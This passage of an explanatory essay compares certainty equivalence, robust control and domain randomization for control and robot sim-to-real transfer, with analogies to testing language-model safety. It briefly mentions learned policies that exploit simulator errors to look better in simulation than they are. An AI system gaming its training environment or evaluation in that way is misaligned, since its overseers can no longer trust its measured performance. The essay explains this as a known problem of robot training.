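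Robust control thus improves at the rate 1/N, as certainty equivalence does. Ignoring constants, though, its leading term is d·‖HF⁻¹‖/N, while that of certainty equivalence is tr(HF⁻¹)/N. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the norm, ‖·‖, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If HF⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 10, 1, 1 and 1, the trace is 13, but d times the norm is 4 × 10 = 40, because the robust bound in effect counts every parameter as if it were the most harmful one. If all the entries were equal, the two terms would be the same.

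Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that this gap is real but have not proved it. They established only an upper limit for robust control, and a method can do better than its upper limit. Their simulations support the conjecture. On a system of three linked states, tested with 500 random seeds, the robust design stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. It then improved more slowly than domain randomization, which eventually matched certainty equivalence.

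The gap may not last as data become plentiful, at least for the regret rule. Regret is then roughly a squared distance between gains, and the ellipsoid is symmetric about the estimate. Moving the gain away from the certainty-equivalent one brings it closer to the optimal gains for some systems in the set but further from those for their mirror images, which raises the largest regret. The regret rule should therefore end up very close to certainty equivalence. This argument doesn't apply to the textbook rule, which targets the high-cost edge of the set.

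The stronger theoretical case for robust control concerns its *burn-in*, the amount of data needed before the guarantee holds. Leaving out factors common to both methods, the burn-in grows as ‖P‖¹⁰ for certainty equivalence, where P is the solution of the Riccati equation, and as the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² for robust control. The radius r describes how much error one controller can tolerate. It is defined so that any set of systems within distance r of the true system contains one whose optimal controller stabilises the whole set, with a fixed limit on the variance.

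In the worked example, ‖P‖ is about 112, so the two powers are roughly 3 × 10²⁰ and 1.6 × 10⁸. The radius r is 0.75, so 1/r² is less than 2. Neither power is a realistic estimate of the data needed, but the difference reflects how the methods work. The guarantee for certainty equivalence requires an estimate so accurate that the controller designed from it is safe on the true system. The robust rule can start from a poor estimate, because a controller that fails on any member of the set has infinite regret, and the rule rejects it whenever an alternative exists. On some systems, however, r is so small that 1/r² is as large as ‖P‖¹⁰, and this advantage disappears.

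### Errors that are harmless alone and dangerous together

The ellipsoid covers every combination of parameter errors within its boundary. Engineers who test one error at a time get much weaker protection. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) gives the example of an espresso machine with one feedback loop for water temperature and another for pressure. An engineer can tune each loop separately, but the loops affect each other, so a safety margin calculated for each loop alone may be misleading.

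A small calculation shows how misleading. Suppose a controlled system has two channels, and the matrix T describes how errors in their strength travel round the loop. Let both diagonal entries of T be ½ and both off-diagonal entries 10. If the channels' strengths are wrong by fractions d₁ and d₂, the system's steady-state equations break down when

1 + ½(d₁ + d₂) − 99.75·d₁·d₂ = 0.

If only one channel has an error, this happens when the error reaches −2, meaning the channel acts at full strength in the wrong direction. If both have equal errors, it happens when each channel is just 9.5% weaker than modelled, so testing the channels separately would make the margin look much larger than it is.

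Doyle's *structured singular value*, written μ (mu), measures the margin for errors that occur together. The designer specifies what form the errors may take, and μ is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such error that makes the system unstable. In Recht's numerical example, a system tolerates errors up to size 2 if every channel has the same error, but only up to 0.004 if errors can also leak from any channel into any other. The two calculations use the same system and controller and differ only in which errors the designer considers possible.

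Safety testing of language models may have the same weakness. A developer might test a model on translated requests and, separately, on misleading tool descriptions, but never on both together. Control theory shows that passing separate tests doesn't prove safety, though it doesn't show that such combinations are dangerous for language models. Allowing for every conceivable combination also has a drawback, because a very wide set makes a controller overly cautious, as the range from 0.3 to 1.8 did in the worked example.

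### Sizing the set from past errors

A designer can also use past prediction errors to determine the size of the set. *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems* (Patel, Rayan and Tewari, 2024) considers engineers who build many variants of a machine, such as airfoils of different shapes. A neural network predicts each variant's dynamics from its design. The researchers trained the network on 800 past designs and measured its errors on another 200.

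The method, *conformal prediction*, then takes a high value from the list of errors, which for 95% coverage is the 191st smallest of the 200. The uncertainty set contains every system within that distance of the network's prediction. If a new design comes from the same source as the old ones, the set contains its true dynamics with at least the chosen probability, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Engineers have only estimates of the true dynamics from recorded runs, but Patel and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds under a mild condition on how the true dynamics are distributed.

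Their controller minimises the worst cost over the set, not the worst regret. They tested it on 1,000 new designs for each of five simulated systems. The extra costs below are medians, expressed as a share of the lowest achievable cost, and exclude the designs on which the controller failed to stabilise the system. The H-infinity figures are for the better of two settings.

| System | Conformal: extra cost | Conformal: unstable | H-infinity: extra cost | H-infinity: unstable |
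|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.1% | 26.7% | not reported | 89.1% |
| Load positioning | 0.1% | 7.2% | 22.9% | 39.8% |
| Rotating pendulum | 14.6% | 66.6% | 10.6% | 67.3% |
| DC microgrid | 0.0% | 40.7% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Nuclear plant | 24.1% | 55.5% | 553% | 53.4% |

The conformal method was clearly better for the airfoil and the load positioner. For the microgrid, H-infinity control was much safer with almost no loss in performance. Patel and colleagues expected H-infinity control to do worse overall because it guards against outside disturbances, whereas the errors here were in the dynamics.

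A controller that stabilised every system in a set with 90% coverage would fail on at most 10% of designs, but the conformal controller failed on more than a quarter in four of the five systems. Either the coverage was much lower, or the search often ended with a controller that did not stabilise the whole set. The convergence proof assumes that every controller tried during the search stabilises the set, and there is no known efficient way to enforce this. Patel and colleagues consider the problem unimportant in practice if the network predicts well. Their results suggest that finding a good controller for a set can be as hard as choosing the set.

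### How much caution is worth paying for

Robust control is often criticized as too conservative. Patel and colleagues attribute much of this conservatism to the uncertainty sets, which engineers often specify by hand or derive from rules that ignore how their models go wrong. Defenders usually reply that every model leaves something out. According to the University of Minnesota slides, even highly detailed models fail to capture some of a system's behaviour, and these gaps are "unknown unknowns". An engineer can allow for them without identifying them by including in the uncertainty set every linear system whose response at each frequency lies within a stated distance of the model's.

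Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, accepts that optimal controllers are fragile but doubts that more mathematics is the main solution. Robust control adds computational and conceptual difficulties, and Recht argues that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes. Such testing can also reveal errors outside the set that the designer chose to guard against.

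On balance, the evidence supports moderate caution. Mild robustness worsened performance by less than 1% in the simple example and improved it in the pole-balancing task, where the model was slightly wrong. Optimizing only for the worst case made performance 24% worse than the optimum, even in the simple example. The complaint is therefore strongest against sets much wider than the likely errors.

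Safety trainers have a harder problem than control engineers because they have no agreed way to measure how far the situations a language model will meet are from those they tested. They therefore can't define a set that contains the "unknown unknowns", as a control engineer can. Conformal prediction doesn't solve this, since its guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the old ones, and users who look for ways around a model's training deliberately break that condition. Trainers also can't calculate the worst case. The opponent's best disturbance has an exact formula in the LQR problem, but Lee and colleagues note that most adversarial problems in machine learning have none.

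A developer can still apply the idea to particular actions, for example by requiring an agent to get confirmation before it deletes files, no matter how confident it is about what the user wants. The developer only needs to judge that a wrong deletion would be far worse than a delay. If the list of such actions grows too long, the agent will keep interrupting harmless work.

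## The case for training on average over many environments

Unlike certainty equivalence and worst-case control, domain randomization gives every system in the uncertainty set influence on the design in proportion to its probability. Robotics engineers adopted it partly because they only have to vary a simulator's settings at random between training runs and can leave the training method unchanged. Fujinami and colleagues later proved that, for the LQR problem, averaging over a suitable distribution reduces excess cost at the same rate as certainty equivalence, up to a constant factor. Whether a distribution is suitable depends mostly on how widely it spreads.

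### How far to spread the distribution

In the one-dimensional example, the designer estimated a at 1.01, the truth was 1.05, and certainty equivalence produced an unstable controller. Suppose the designer instead averages evenly over an interval around 1.01. The cost formula for that system gives these results:

| Distance covered either side of 1.01 | Cost if a = 1.01 (estimate right) | Cost if a = 1.05 (the truth) |
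|---|---|---|
| 0 (certainty equivalence) | 44 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 44 | infinite |
| 0.02 | 45 | about 1,200 |
| 0.03 | 47 | 223 |
| 0.04 | 51 | 146 |
| 0.10 | 85 | 120 |
| 0.20 | 155 | 180 |

An interval of 0.01 either side of the estimate is too narrow to help. An interval of 0.03 still doesn't include the true value, but the resulting controller stabilises the true system and would have added only 3 to the cost if the estimate had been right. Widening the interval from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the cost both on the true system and in the case where the estimate is right.

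Fujinami and colleagues capture this trade-off in a bound for any sufficiently narrow distribution whose mean is the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with enough data,

excess cost ≤ 8·tr(HF⁻¹)/N + 2·tr(VH) + 16·‖HF⁻¹‖·log(2/δ)/N + terms that shrink faster.

N, H and F mean the same as in the robust bound. The first term is the performance lost to estimation error, a loss that certainty equivalence also incurs. The third term accounts for the chance that the data set is unrepresentative.

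The second term is the cost added by training on a spread of parameter values. V is the covariance matrix of the sampling distribution, so it measures how widely the designer varies each parameter, and H gives the most weight to variation in the parameters that affect the cost most. This term does not contain N, so if the designer never narrows the distribution, it stays the same while the others fall to zero. In the table, a designer who has established that a is exactly 1.01, but still trains on 0.10 either side, has a cost of 85 per step instead of 44, however many more experiments they run.

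For the second term to keep pace with the first, the variance must shrink as 1/N. A uniform distribution over the confidence ellipsoid does this automatically, because the ellipsoid's width shrinks as 1/√N. With d unknown parameters, this choice gives the main theorem:

excess cost ≤ 40·(1 + log(2/δ)/d)·tr(HF⁻¹)/N + 16·‖HF⁻¹‖·log(2/δ)/N + terms that shrink faster.

The leading term contains the trace of HF⁻¹, as in certainty equivalence, rather than the larger d·‖HF⁻¹‖ of the robust bound. The spread raises the constant from 8 to 40 but does not change the rate.

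The bound alone gives no reason to randomize, because it is smallest when V is zero, where the distribution has no spread and the method reduces to certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues chose the ellipsoid to get as much spread as possible without harming the long-run rate, hoping the spread would help when data are scarce.

The bound probably overstates how much a small spread adds to the cost. Averaging over a narrow distribution shifts the best gain in proportion to the variance, and the cost rises with the square of that shift. In the table's middle column, the extra cost before rounding is about 0.1 for an interval of ±0.01 and 1.1 for ±0.02. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the extra cost by about eleven, whereas a cost proportional to the variance would only quadruple. With plentiful data the ellipsoid is very tight, so the averaged controller should be almost identical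 to the certainty-equivalent one.

### How an average can rule out disaster

In the LQR problem, an unstable system has infinite cost, so good results on other systems cannot offset it in the average, as they usually can with bad results. If a ranges from 0.97 to 1.05, a gain of −0.049 fails only when a is 1.049 or more, which is about 1% of the interval, but its average cost is still infinite. A finite average requires a gain stronger than −0.05, and the best choice is −0.071. In effect, averaging rejects every controller that fails on a non-negligible share of the systems and picks the best average performer from the rest.

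This works only if the penalty for failure is infinite, and in practice designers often cap it. In a pendulum experiment by Fujinami and colleagues, any position more than 45 degrees from upright incurred a penalty of 50 per step. The controller planned for 15 sampled pendulums at once. If one of them fell, the average penalty would rise by at most about 3.3 per step, and small reductions for the other 14 could outweigh that. A capped penalty affects the average only in proportion to how often failure occurs in the sample, so rare failures have little effect.

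A designer who finds this too lenient can give costly systems more weight. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, tried replacing the average with the *entropic risk*,

(1/t)·log(average of exp(t·cost)).

When t is close to zero, the objective is close to the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the worst case. Training weights each system's gradient in proportion to exp(t·cost). Suppose a controller's costs on three systems are 90, 127 and 230, as in the earlier domain-randomized design. With t = 0.01, the system with the highest cost gets 62% of the weight instead of a third. The method worked in simulation, but no one has yet proved that it converges.

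### What the experiments showed

In the three-state test with 500 random seeds, Fujinami and colleagues found that averaging and robust control both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Averaging overtook robust control as data accumulated, though the robust controller was only an approximation that considered 30 systems sampled from the ellipsoid.

The pendulum is nonlinear, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Its mass, length and gravity were unknown, and the data came from short runs with random torques, starting from the hanging position. Over 100 seeds, averaging outperformed certainty equivalence when data were scarce, and the two improved at the same rate as data increased. Fujinami and colleagues suggest that a controller based on a poor estimate may apply too little effort to keep the pendulum up, whereas one based on 15 different pendulums applies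 enough for all of them. The experiment didn't compare either method with a robust controller. The researchers also set the spread by hand, as a radius of 2 divided by the number of runs, so it shrank faster than the theorem's ellipsoid would.

Nobody has proved that randomizing works better with little data, which is the main practical reason to do it. The proven burn-in is longer for averaging than for certainty equivalence. It grows as the eleventh power of ‖P‖ rather than the tenth, and it also contains the sixteenth power of ‖B‖ when ‖B‖ is above 1. In the one-dimensional example, this makes it about a hundred times longer. The obstacle to a better proof is that a controller with a good average over a wide distribution might still perform very badly close to the true system. Fujinami and colleagues could not exclude this, although it did not seem to happen in their tests.

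### What happens to the systems that the algorithm skips

The algorithm behind the three-state results starts from the certainty-equivalent gain, samples a list of systems and repeatedly adjusts the gain to lower their total cost. It leaves unstable systems out of each update until the current gain happens to stabilise them, because their cost is infinite and has no usable gradient.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the sampled values of a are 0.97, 1.01 and 1.05, and the starting gain is −0.042. That gain doesn't stabilize the system with a = 1.05, so the algorithm averages over only the other two. The system with a = 0.97 is stable without any control and pulls the gain towards zero. With small steps, the algorithm settles at a gain of about −0.036, where the average cost over those two systems is about 31 and the third is still unstable. The average over all three is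 lowest at a gain of −0.084, where it is about 72.

For safety, this shortcut is worse than an ordinary approximation. The average was protective because an unstable system had infinite cost, but the algorithm gives that system a weight of zero. The designer then sees an average cost lower than the true one. Anyone who trains an agent and discards the runs that crashed makes the same mistake. A simple check is to count the sampled systems on which the final controller fails. Fujinami and colleagues report that the algorithm converged in their experiments when the steps were small enough, but they have no proof that it finds the controller that is best on average.

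Their follow-up paper removes the need to skip anything. Fujinami and colleagues use a method called *discount annealing*, which first shrinks A and B until every sampled system is stable without control. They optimise the average cost for these scaled-down systems, bring A and B slightly closer to their real values, and optimise again, starting from the controller they already have. Once the matrices are back to full size, the controller provably stabilises every sampled system, provided the systems are close enough together. For the one-dimensional example, the proof would require all values of a to lie within about 10⁻¹⁷ of each other, which seems far stricter than necessary in practice. In simulations, distance between the systems prevented convergence only when no single controller could stabilise them all.

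Under the same condition, Fujinami and colleagues also bounded how far the controller's average cost over the whole distribution can exceed the minimum. The bound holds with high probability and tightens as more systems are sampled. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) instead draws new systems at every step, as robotics engineers usually do. It proves that this method converges to the best controller for the whole distribution if each step uses enough samples. With the same amount of computation, the method also produced better and more consistent controllers than using a fixed list. The proof again assumes a narrow distribution, and it requires a starting controller that stabilises every system in that distribution.

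### Policies that learn which environment they are in

Sometimes no fixed gain can stabilise every system. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee et al., 2026) gives an example in which a is either 1.1 or −1.1. A gain strong enough to control one system makes the other more unstable. A controller that uses one earlier state can stabilise both by setting the input to −0.21 times the previous state. When a is 1.1, successive states tend to have the same sign, and when a is −1.1 they tend to alternate. The previous state therefore provides information about a that the current state alone does not, and the same rule counteracts the growth in both systems.

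Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, analysed policies that can remember everything so far. Their designer has M simulators, one of which matches reality exactly, and trains on them with equal probability. The policy then runs in the real environment for H steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the policy can find out which one it is in, and its regret grows only as a power of log H. If some are nearly alike, its regret is at most proportional to

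D·√(M³·H·log(MH)).

The loss per step therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√H. Chen and colleagues also proved that every policy has a regret of at least order √(DMH) on some set of simulators.

D is the longest time that the policy should need, on average, to get from any state to any other. It is finite only if the policy can recover from every mistake. Without assuming that it can, Chen and colleagues constructed a case in which the regret is proportional to H, so the policy loses a fixed amount at every step. Memory lets a policy try something, see what happens and adjust, but this doesn't help if the first attempt destroys something irreplaceable.

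Part of the dependence on M comes from averaging. Suppose some policy has a regret of at most C in every simulator. The domain-randomized policy has the best average result, so its average regret is also at most C. But its regret may be spread unevenly, and all of it, up to M·C, could fall on the one simulator that matches reality.

With a continuous range of simulators, 1/ν replaces M in the guarantee, where ν is the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. Widening the range can therefore weaken the guarantee. If a designer doubles the ranges of ten independent, uniformly sampled parameters as a precaution, and the true values were already inside the original ranges, ν falls by a factor of about 1,000 and the guarantee weakens by the same factor.

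### Fitting the distribution to real data

A designer who has recordings from the real system can use them to choose the distribution. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that needs only a log of states, actions and next states. The method assumes a bell-shaped distribution over the simulator's parameters and finds the mean and covariance that make the recorded transitions most probable. The designer then trains the policy on simulators drawn from that distribution.

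Fickinger and colleagues proved that, as the log grows, the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. The theorem gives no rate, so a designer can't use it to work out how much data is enough. It also requires the log to contain situations that reveal the parameters. If a robot arm has only ever lifted light objects, its log may be consistent with many motor strengths. The method then converges to the set of distributions that explain the log equally well, and more data of the same kind will not narrow that set.

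A more serious problem is misspecification, when no setting of the simulator matches reality. As data accumulates, the fitted distribution then approaches the simulator's best imitation of the real system. Fickinger and colleagues bound the regret by the policy's regret in the fitted model plus a penalty proportional to H²·Δ, where H is the number of steps and Δ is the largest difference between the real and fitted probabilities of what happens next. More data cannot reduce Δ below what the simulator's best fit allows. With 100 steps and a Δ of 0.01, H²·Δ is 100, which is the largest possible regret, so the bound guarantees nothing.

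The LQR theorem has the same limitation, though it is harder to see. The confidence ellipsoid measures only how much the estimate would vary from one data set to another. If the real system is not linear, the ellipsoid still shrinks around the best-fitting linear model as data accumulate, so the designer trains on an ever narrower range of systems that excludes the real one. Fujinami and colleagues nevertheless consider robustness to misspecification a key reason for the success of domain randomization in robotics. Their theorem explains why averaging sacrifices little performance when the model class is right, but it does not explain why averaging helps robots whose simulators are wrong.

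### Who chooses the distribution, and on what evidence

In the LQR theorem, the data determine the distribution once the designer has chosen a confidence level. In robotics, engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the real machine and then choose ranges they expect to cover the remaining uncertainty. Matni and colleagues count this as design for "known unknowns" and propose monitoring the system in operation to catch the unknowns it misses.

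One form of monitoring needs no randomization distribution. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) train a policy to imitate an expert and compare it with other policies that fit the same demonstrations. The policy stops at the first situation where any of the others would act differently. Goel, Pei and Wang prove that it rarely stops in the training environment and that, in a new environment, it does almost as well as the expert until it stops, however much the dynamics have changed. The designer still needs recordings of the states the expert passes through in the new environment, and stopping must be safe.

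Language model trainers have the least evidence for choosing weights. Zhou and colleagues weighted all their tool disturbances equally, which in effect assumes that each matters equally. Trainers could use logs of real use to choose better weights for common faults, much as Fickinger and colleagues fit a simulator to recorded transitions. But those logs come from tasks that users attempted with earlier models, and a more capable agent will get different tasks and wider permissions. Trainers have to choose the weights for those by judgement, and the theorems offer no protection if the trainers leave out the situation that the agent meets.

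## Does training in varied simulators carry over to real robots?

The theorems on averaging assume that some setting of the simulator matches or nearly matches the real world. No robot simulator fully meets that condition, yet policies trained in randomized simulators have worked on real robots since 2017. The clearest failures have come when a robot encountered something that its simulator could not represent at any setting.

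### Early successes

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. They used unrealistic images from a simulator that gave every surface a random colour or pattern and varied the lights, camera position and clutter. In most tests the network had first been trained on real photographs, but a network trained only on simulated images did nearly as well with enough data. The average error was about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot using two of the most accurate detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

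Some kinds of variation mattered much more than others. When the researchers left clutter out of the training images, the error for an object on its own hardly changed, but the error with other objects in view rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied the physics instead of the images. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target. For each practice run in the simulator, they drew new values for 95 quantities, including masses, friction and the delay between commands. Some ranges were very wide, such as the damping of each joint, which varied from a fifth of its default value to 20 times the default. They did little to calibrate the simulator and never trained on the real arm.

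| Policy | Success in varied simulations | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, everything randomized | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| No memory, everything randomized | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, nothing randomized | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Memory, arm masses fixed | not reported | 64% | 22 |
| Memory, puck friction fixed | not reported | 48% | 27 |
| Memory, command delay fixed | not reported | 29% | 17 |
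| Memory, no sensor noise | not reported | 25% | 12 |

Among policies without memory, randomization raised the success rate on the real arm from zero to 67%. Adding memory raised it to 89%, which fits the theoretical result that a policy can use its history to work out which environment it is in. The policy trained without randomization succeeded in about half of the varied simulations, so even a fairly demanding simulated test did not predict its complete failure on the real arm.

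The last four rows each show the result when the researchers stopped varying one factor. Fixing the command delay did far more harm than fixing the masses of the arm's parts. With so few trials the exact ranking is uncertain, but a fall from 89% to below 30% is too large to be due to chance. An engineer might easily have guessed that the masses mattered more and spent the effort on measuring them.

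OpenAI then used randomized images and physics to train a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom to turn an object between its fingers. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (He and Xu, 2026) describes how the company extended this to a Rubik's Cube in 2019 with *automatic domain randomization*, which widens the randomization ranges as the policy improves. Training starts on an easy problem, and the designer doesn't have to fix the final width in advance.

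### Transfer in 2025 and 2026

Simulated training is now standard for walking robots. A survey by He and Xu of 232 works up to November 2026 includes a four-legged robot that learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes of simulated training and on rough ground in about twenty. Thousands of copies of the robot practised in parallel. Another system beat human world champions at drone racing.

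Many of these successes needed more than randomization. The drone-racing researchers corrected their simulator with data from real flights. In an early experiment with a four-legged robot, varying the physics was not enough. The researchers first had to improve their model of the motors, and then they randomized only what remained uncertain. In the one-dimensional example, this is like moving the estimate closer to the truth before choosing an interval around it.

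Aljalbout and colleagues still rank the reality gap among the most pressing problems in robotics. Contact is especially hard to simulate, because real materials deform and alternate between sticking and slipping, while simulators use simplified formulas to stay fast. A policy may learn to exploit errors in those formulas, which makes it look better in simulation than it is. Robots also wear, so a simulator that matched a robot when it was new may no longer match it a year later.

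Relying on camera images is less of an obstacle to transfer than it was, but it still lowers success rates somewhat. He and Xu cite a system that reconstructs real scenes inside a simulator. Policies trained in those reconstructions succeeded in 86% of real-world trials, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

The evidence has weaknesses. He and Xu graded one main claim from each of 185 papers on robot transfer of all kinds, including transfer between tasks and between robots. In 78% of the papers, the experiment isolated the effect of what was transferred, but only 8% also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication of any claim. A success rate from this literature therefore usually describes one robot in one laboratory.

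### The measured effect of width

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, compared three widths of the range for TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg. They measured how far the robot's forward speed typically strayed from the commanded speed.

| Randomization | Mass of each part, relative to default | Motor strength | Longest delay | Forward-speed error |
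|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | ±10% | 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Middle | 0.6 to 1.4 | ±20% | 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | ±30% | 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The narrow range gave an error 71% larger than the middle range did, and the wide range gave an error 32% larger. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed, so the trade-off appeared in only one of three measures. The paper gives a single figure for each width and does not show how much it would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

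These figures almost certainly come from simulation. The paper doesn't state where the comparison ran, but the middle figure is identical to the result of another test, in which the policies learned in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and then walked in another, MuJoCo. Switching simulators would also explain why the narrow range did worst here under supposedly normal conditions, even though narrow randomization does almost no harm in the one-dimensional example when the estimate is right. If the two simulators differ slightly, the estimate was a little wrong even in the "normal" test. The error should then fall and rise again as the range widens, which is the pattern the one-dimensional example showed on the true system.

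Cha and colleagues used the middle range for their hardware tests. The randomized policies followed commands well on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. When the researchers changed the robot's feet, added batteries and had it walk on a gym mat 6 cm thick, it fell with all three randomized policies, each from a separate training run.

Varying the same quantities over wider ranges would not have reproduced the mat. Cha and colleagues show that changing a mass or a friction coefficient in the simulator has the same effect as adding some extra torque at the joints. The simulator's formulas limit which torques can be added this way, and formulas for hard ground cannot produce the torques that arise on a soft mat. The uncertainty set was therefore misspecified, because it did not include the real conditions.

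Their alternative still trains on random environments but draws them from a richer set. At the start of each practice run, the simulator creates a small neural network with random weights. This network takes the robot's state as input and adds a torque of up to 50 newton metres at each joint. Only half of the simulated robots receive these disturbances, because the robots need some undisturbed practice to learn a proper gait. All the policies trained this way crossed the mat.

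The new method also did better in simulated tests. Under random variation in the ranges that ordinary randomization uses, 99.7% of the new method's runs succeeded, compared with 94.1% for policies trained on that variation. When the researchers added a spring to every joint, which neither method had trained for, the ordinary policies stopped or collapsed. The new policies kept walking, but at 0.36 m/s, less than half the commanded 0.8 m/s.

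### A safety limit that every simulator gets slightly wrong

A robot often has both a task and a safety limit, such as a cap on how often it may hit obstacles. Ordinary domain randomization trains the robot to maximise its average reward across the simulators while meeting the safety limit only on average. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a robot trained this way can break the limit in reality even if every simulator is very accurate.

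In their counterexample, the robot makes a single decision between a bold and a careful action. Each action leads by chance to either a busy state or an idle state. In the busy state, the robot earns a reward of 1 and incurs a safety cost of 1 at every later step. In the idle state, both are 0. Suppose each step counts 1% less than the one before, so that reaching the busy state adds 99 to both the total reward and the total safety cost. The simulators underestimate the chance of reaching the busy state by one percentage point.

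| Action | Chance of busy state in every simulator | Safety cost in simulation | Chance in reality | Safety cost in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 51% | 50.49 | 52% | 51.48 |
| Careful | 50% | 49.50 | 51% | 50.49 |

With a budget of 50.49, both actions look safe in simulation. Domain randomization picks the bold one because it earns more, but its real cost exceeds the budget. Only the careful action is safe in reality. The same thing happens with any nonzero error, however small.

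All the simulators in this example err in the same direction, so reweighting them doesn't help. Worst-case design over the same simulators would also choose the bold action, because reality is worse than any of them predicts. The breach is small, at 2% of the budget, and shrinks as the simulators improve. The example proves that averaging offers no guarantee at the limit, but not that averaging is dangerous.

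To fix this, As and colleagues add a margin to the safety cost and leave the reward alone. In the example, the one-point error changes the cost by 0.99. Adding 0.99 to both simulated costs puts the bold action over the budget and leaves the careful one exactly on it.

A real designer doesn't know the size of the error, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement between simulators. At every step of training, the method:

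1. takes the robot's current state and action and runs them through several copies of the simulator with different physical parameters;
2. measures the variance of the predicted next states;
3. multiplies it by a constant λ (lambda) that the designer chooses, and adds the result to the safety cost.

The policy still maximises its average reward but must keep this inflated cost within the budget, so it avoids situations where small physical differences would change the outcome. This method is pessimistic only about safety, which resembles the compromise from the LQR experiments, where caution was used only to rule out unstable controllers.

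As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then tested them on a fast remote-controlled car, with five trials for each policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with ten. SPiDR stayed within the safety limit on both machines. Ordinary randomization had met the limit in simulation but exceeded it on both machines by a wide margin, far more than the tiny breach in the counterexample.

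The margin did little harm to performance. On the car, SPiDR did better at the task because the ordinary policies drove too fast and overshot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved to the real robot. SPiDR completed every trial there without a fall, while RAMU, a method designed for robustness, followed its commands in only 12% of trials. The researchers ran RAMU with its default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the difference.

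The safety proof requires a margin at least as large as the harm from the simulators' error. Disagreement between simulators is a reasonable guide to that error only if reality lies close to them. If every simulator models hard ground, their predictions may all match when the real robot is on a soft mat, so the margin will be small exactly where the robot is about to fall. SPiDR protects well against errors in quantities the designer thought to vary, but much less well against effects the designer left out.

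### Recht's objection

Control theorist Ben Recht argues in *Reticulating Splines* (2026) that a simulator has to be "perfect in exactly the right places" and that designers usually can't know beforehand which places those are, or which effects they can safely leave out. Extra detail doesn't always help. Recht cites a study of autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model worked as well as a more accurate one. But two systems that behave almost identically on their own can behave completely differently once a controller acts on them.

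In a companion post, *Purposeful Predictions* (2026), Recht also questions what "high fidelity" could mean. Engineers build simulations to compare strategies, so a simulator's accuracy matters only where it affects that comparison. Peng and colleagues found, by testing the policies on the real puck-pushing arm, that what mattered there was the delays and the sensor noise.

Recht points out that measuring the robot more carefully is difficult because expensive robots run with their basic controllers on, to protect themselves and people nearby, and recordings of a controlled system don't reveal its separate parameters. In the one-dimensional system, the next state is a·x + b·u plus noise, where the true values are a = 1.05 and b = 1. If the controller sets u = −0.106·x, each step multiplies the state by 1.05 − 0.106 = 0.944, apart from noise. A system with a = 1.103 and b = 1.5 would shrink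 by the same factor, since 1.103 − 0.159 = 0.944, so recordings of normal operation fit both systems equally well.

The two systems behave differently when the designer changes the gain. With a gentler gain of −0.06, the true system has a factor of 0.99 and is stable, but the other has a factor of 1.013 and is unstable. The designer can't tell from the recordings whether the gentler gain is safe.

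Recht's conclusion is too strong if the engineer can add small random signals to the input. The engineer can estimate b from the response to a known signal, which is why the LQR experiments relied on random inputs. On a large robot, though, the signals must be too small to cause the accident the engineer is trying to prevent. They also provide information only about the model's parameters, so they can't account for a gym mat, which no value of a or b describes.

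Engineers therefore often deploy the robot, see what goes wrong, add the missing effect to the simulator, retrain and deploy again. Recht says this approach infuriates older control theorists but has worked well so far.

### Repairing the simulator or adapting on the robot

Real data can fix some simulator errors without anyone identifying their cause. He and Xu describe a team that replaced the formulas for a four-legged robot's motors with a neural network trained on recordings. Policies trained in the corrected simulator worked on the real robot straight away and could get up after a fall. Other methods adjust the randomization until simulated movements match recorded ones.

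Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) address Recht's problem more directly in *How to train simulators that don't fool reinforcement learning agents*. They train a simulator through a game against a policy that looks for errors to exploit. The simulator then improves where its errors would change a policy's behaviour, without anyone having to identify those places in advance. In their experiments, policies trained purely in such simulators matched policies trained in the real environment. The approach is promising, but a physical robot would still have to supply enough real data to expose the errors.

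A robot can also adapt while it operates. In *rapid motor adaptation*, covered in He and Xu's survey, the robot estimates current conditions from its recent movements and adjusts within a fraction of a second. It learns to do this in simulation and needs no further training afterwards. A humanoid called Digit walked outdoors using a similar method, with a network that took its recent observations and actions as input.

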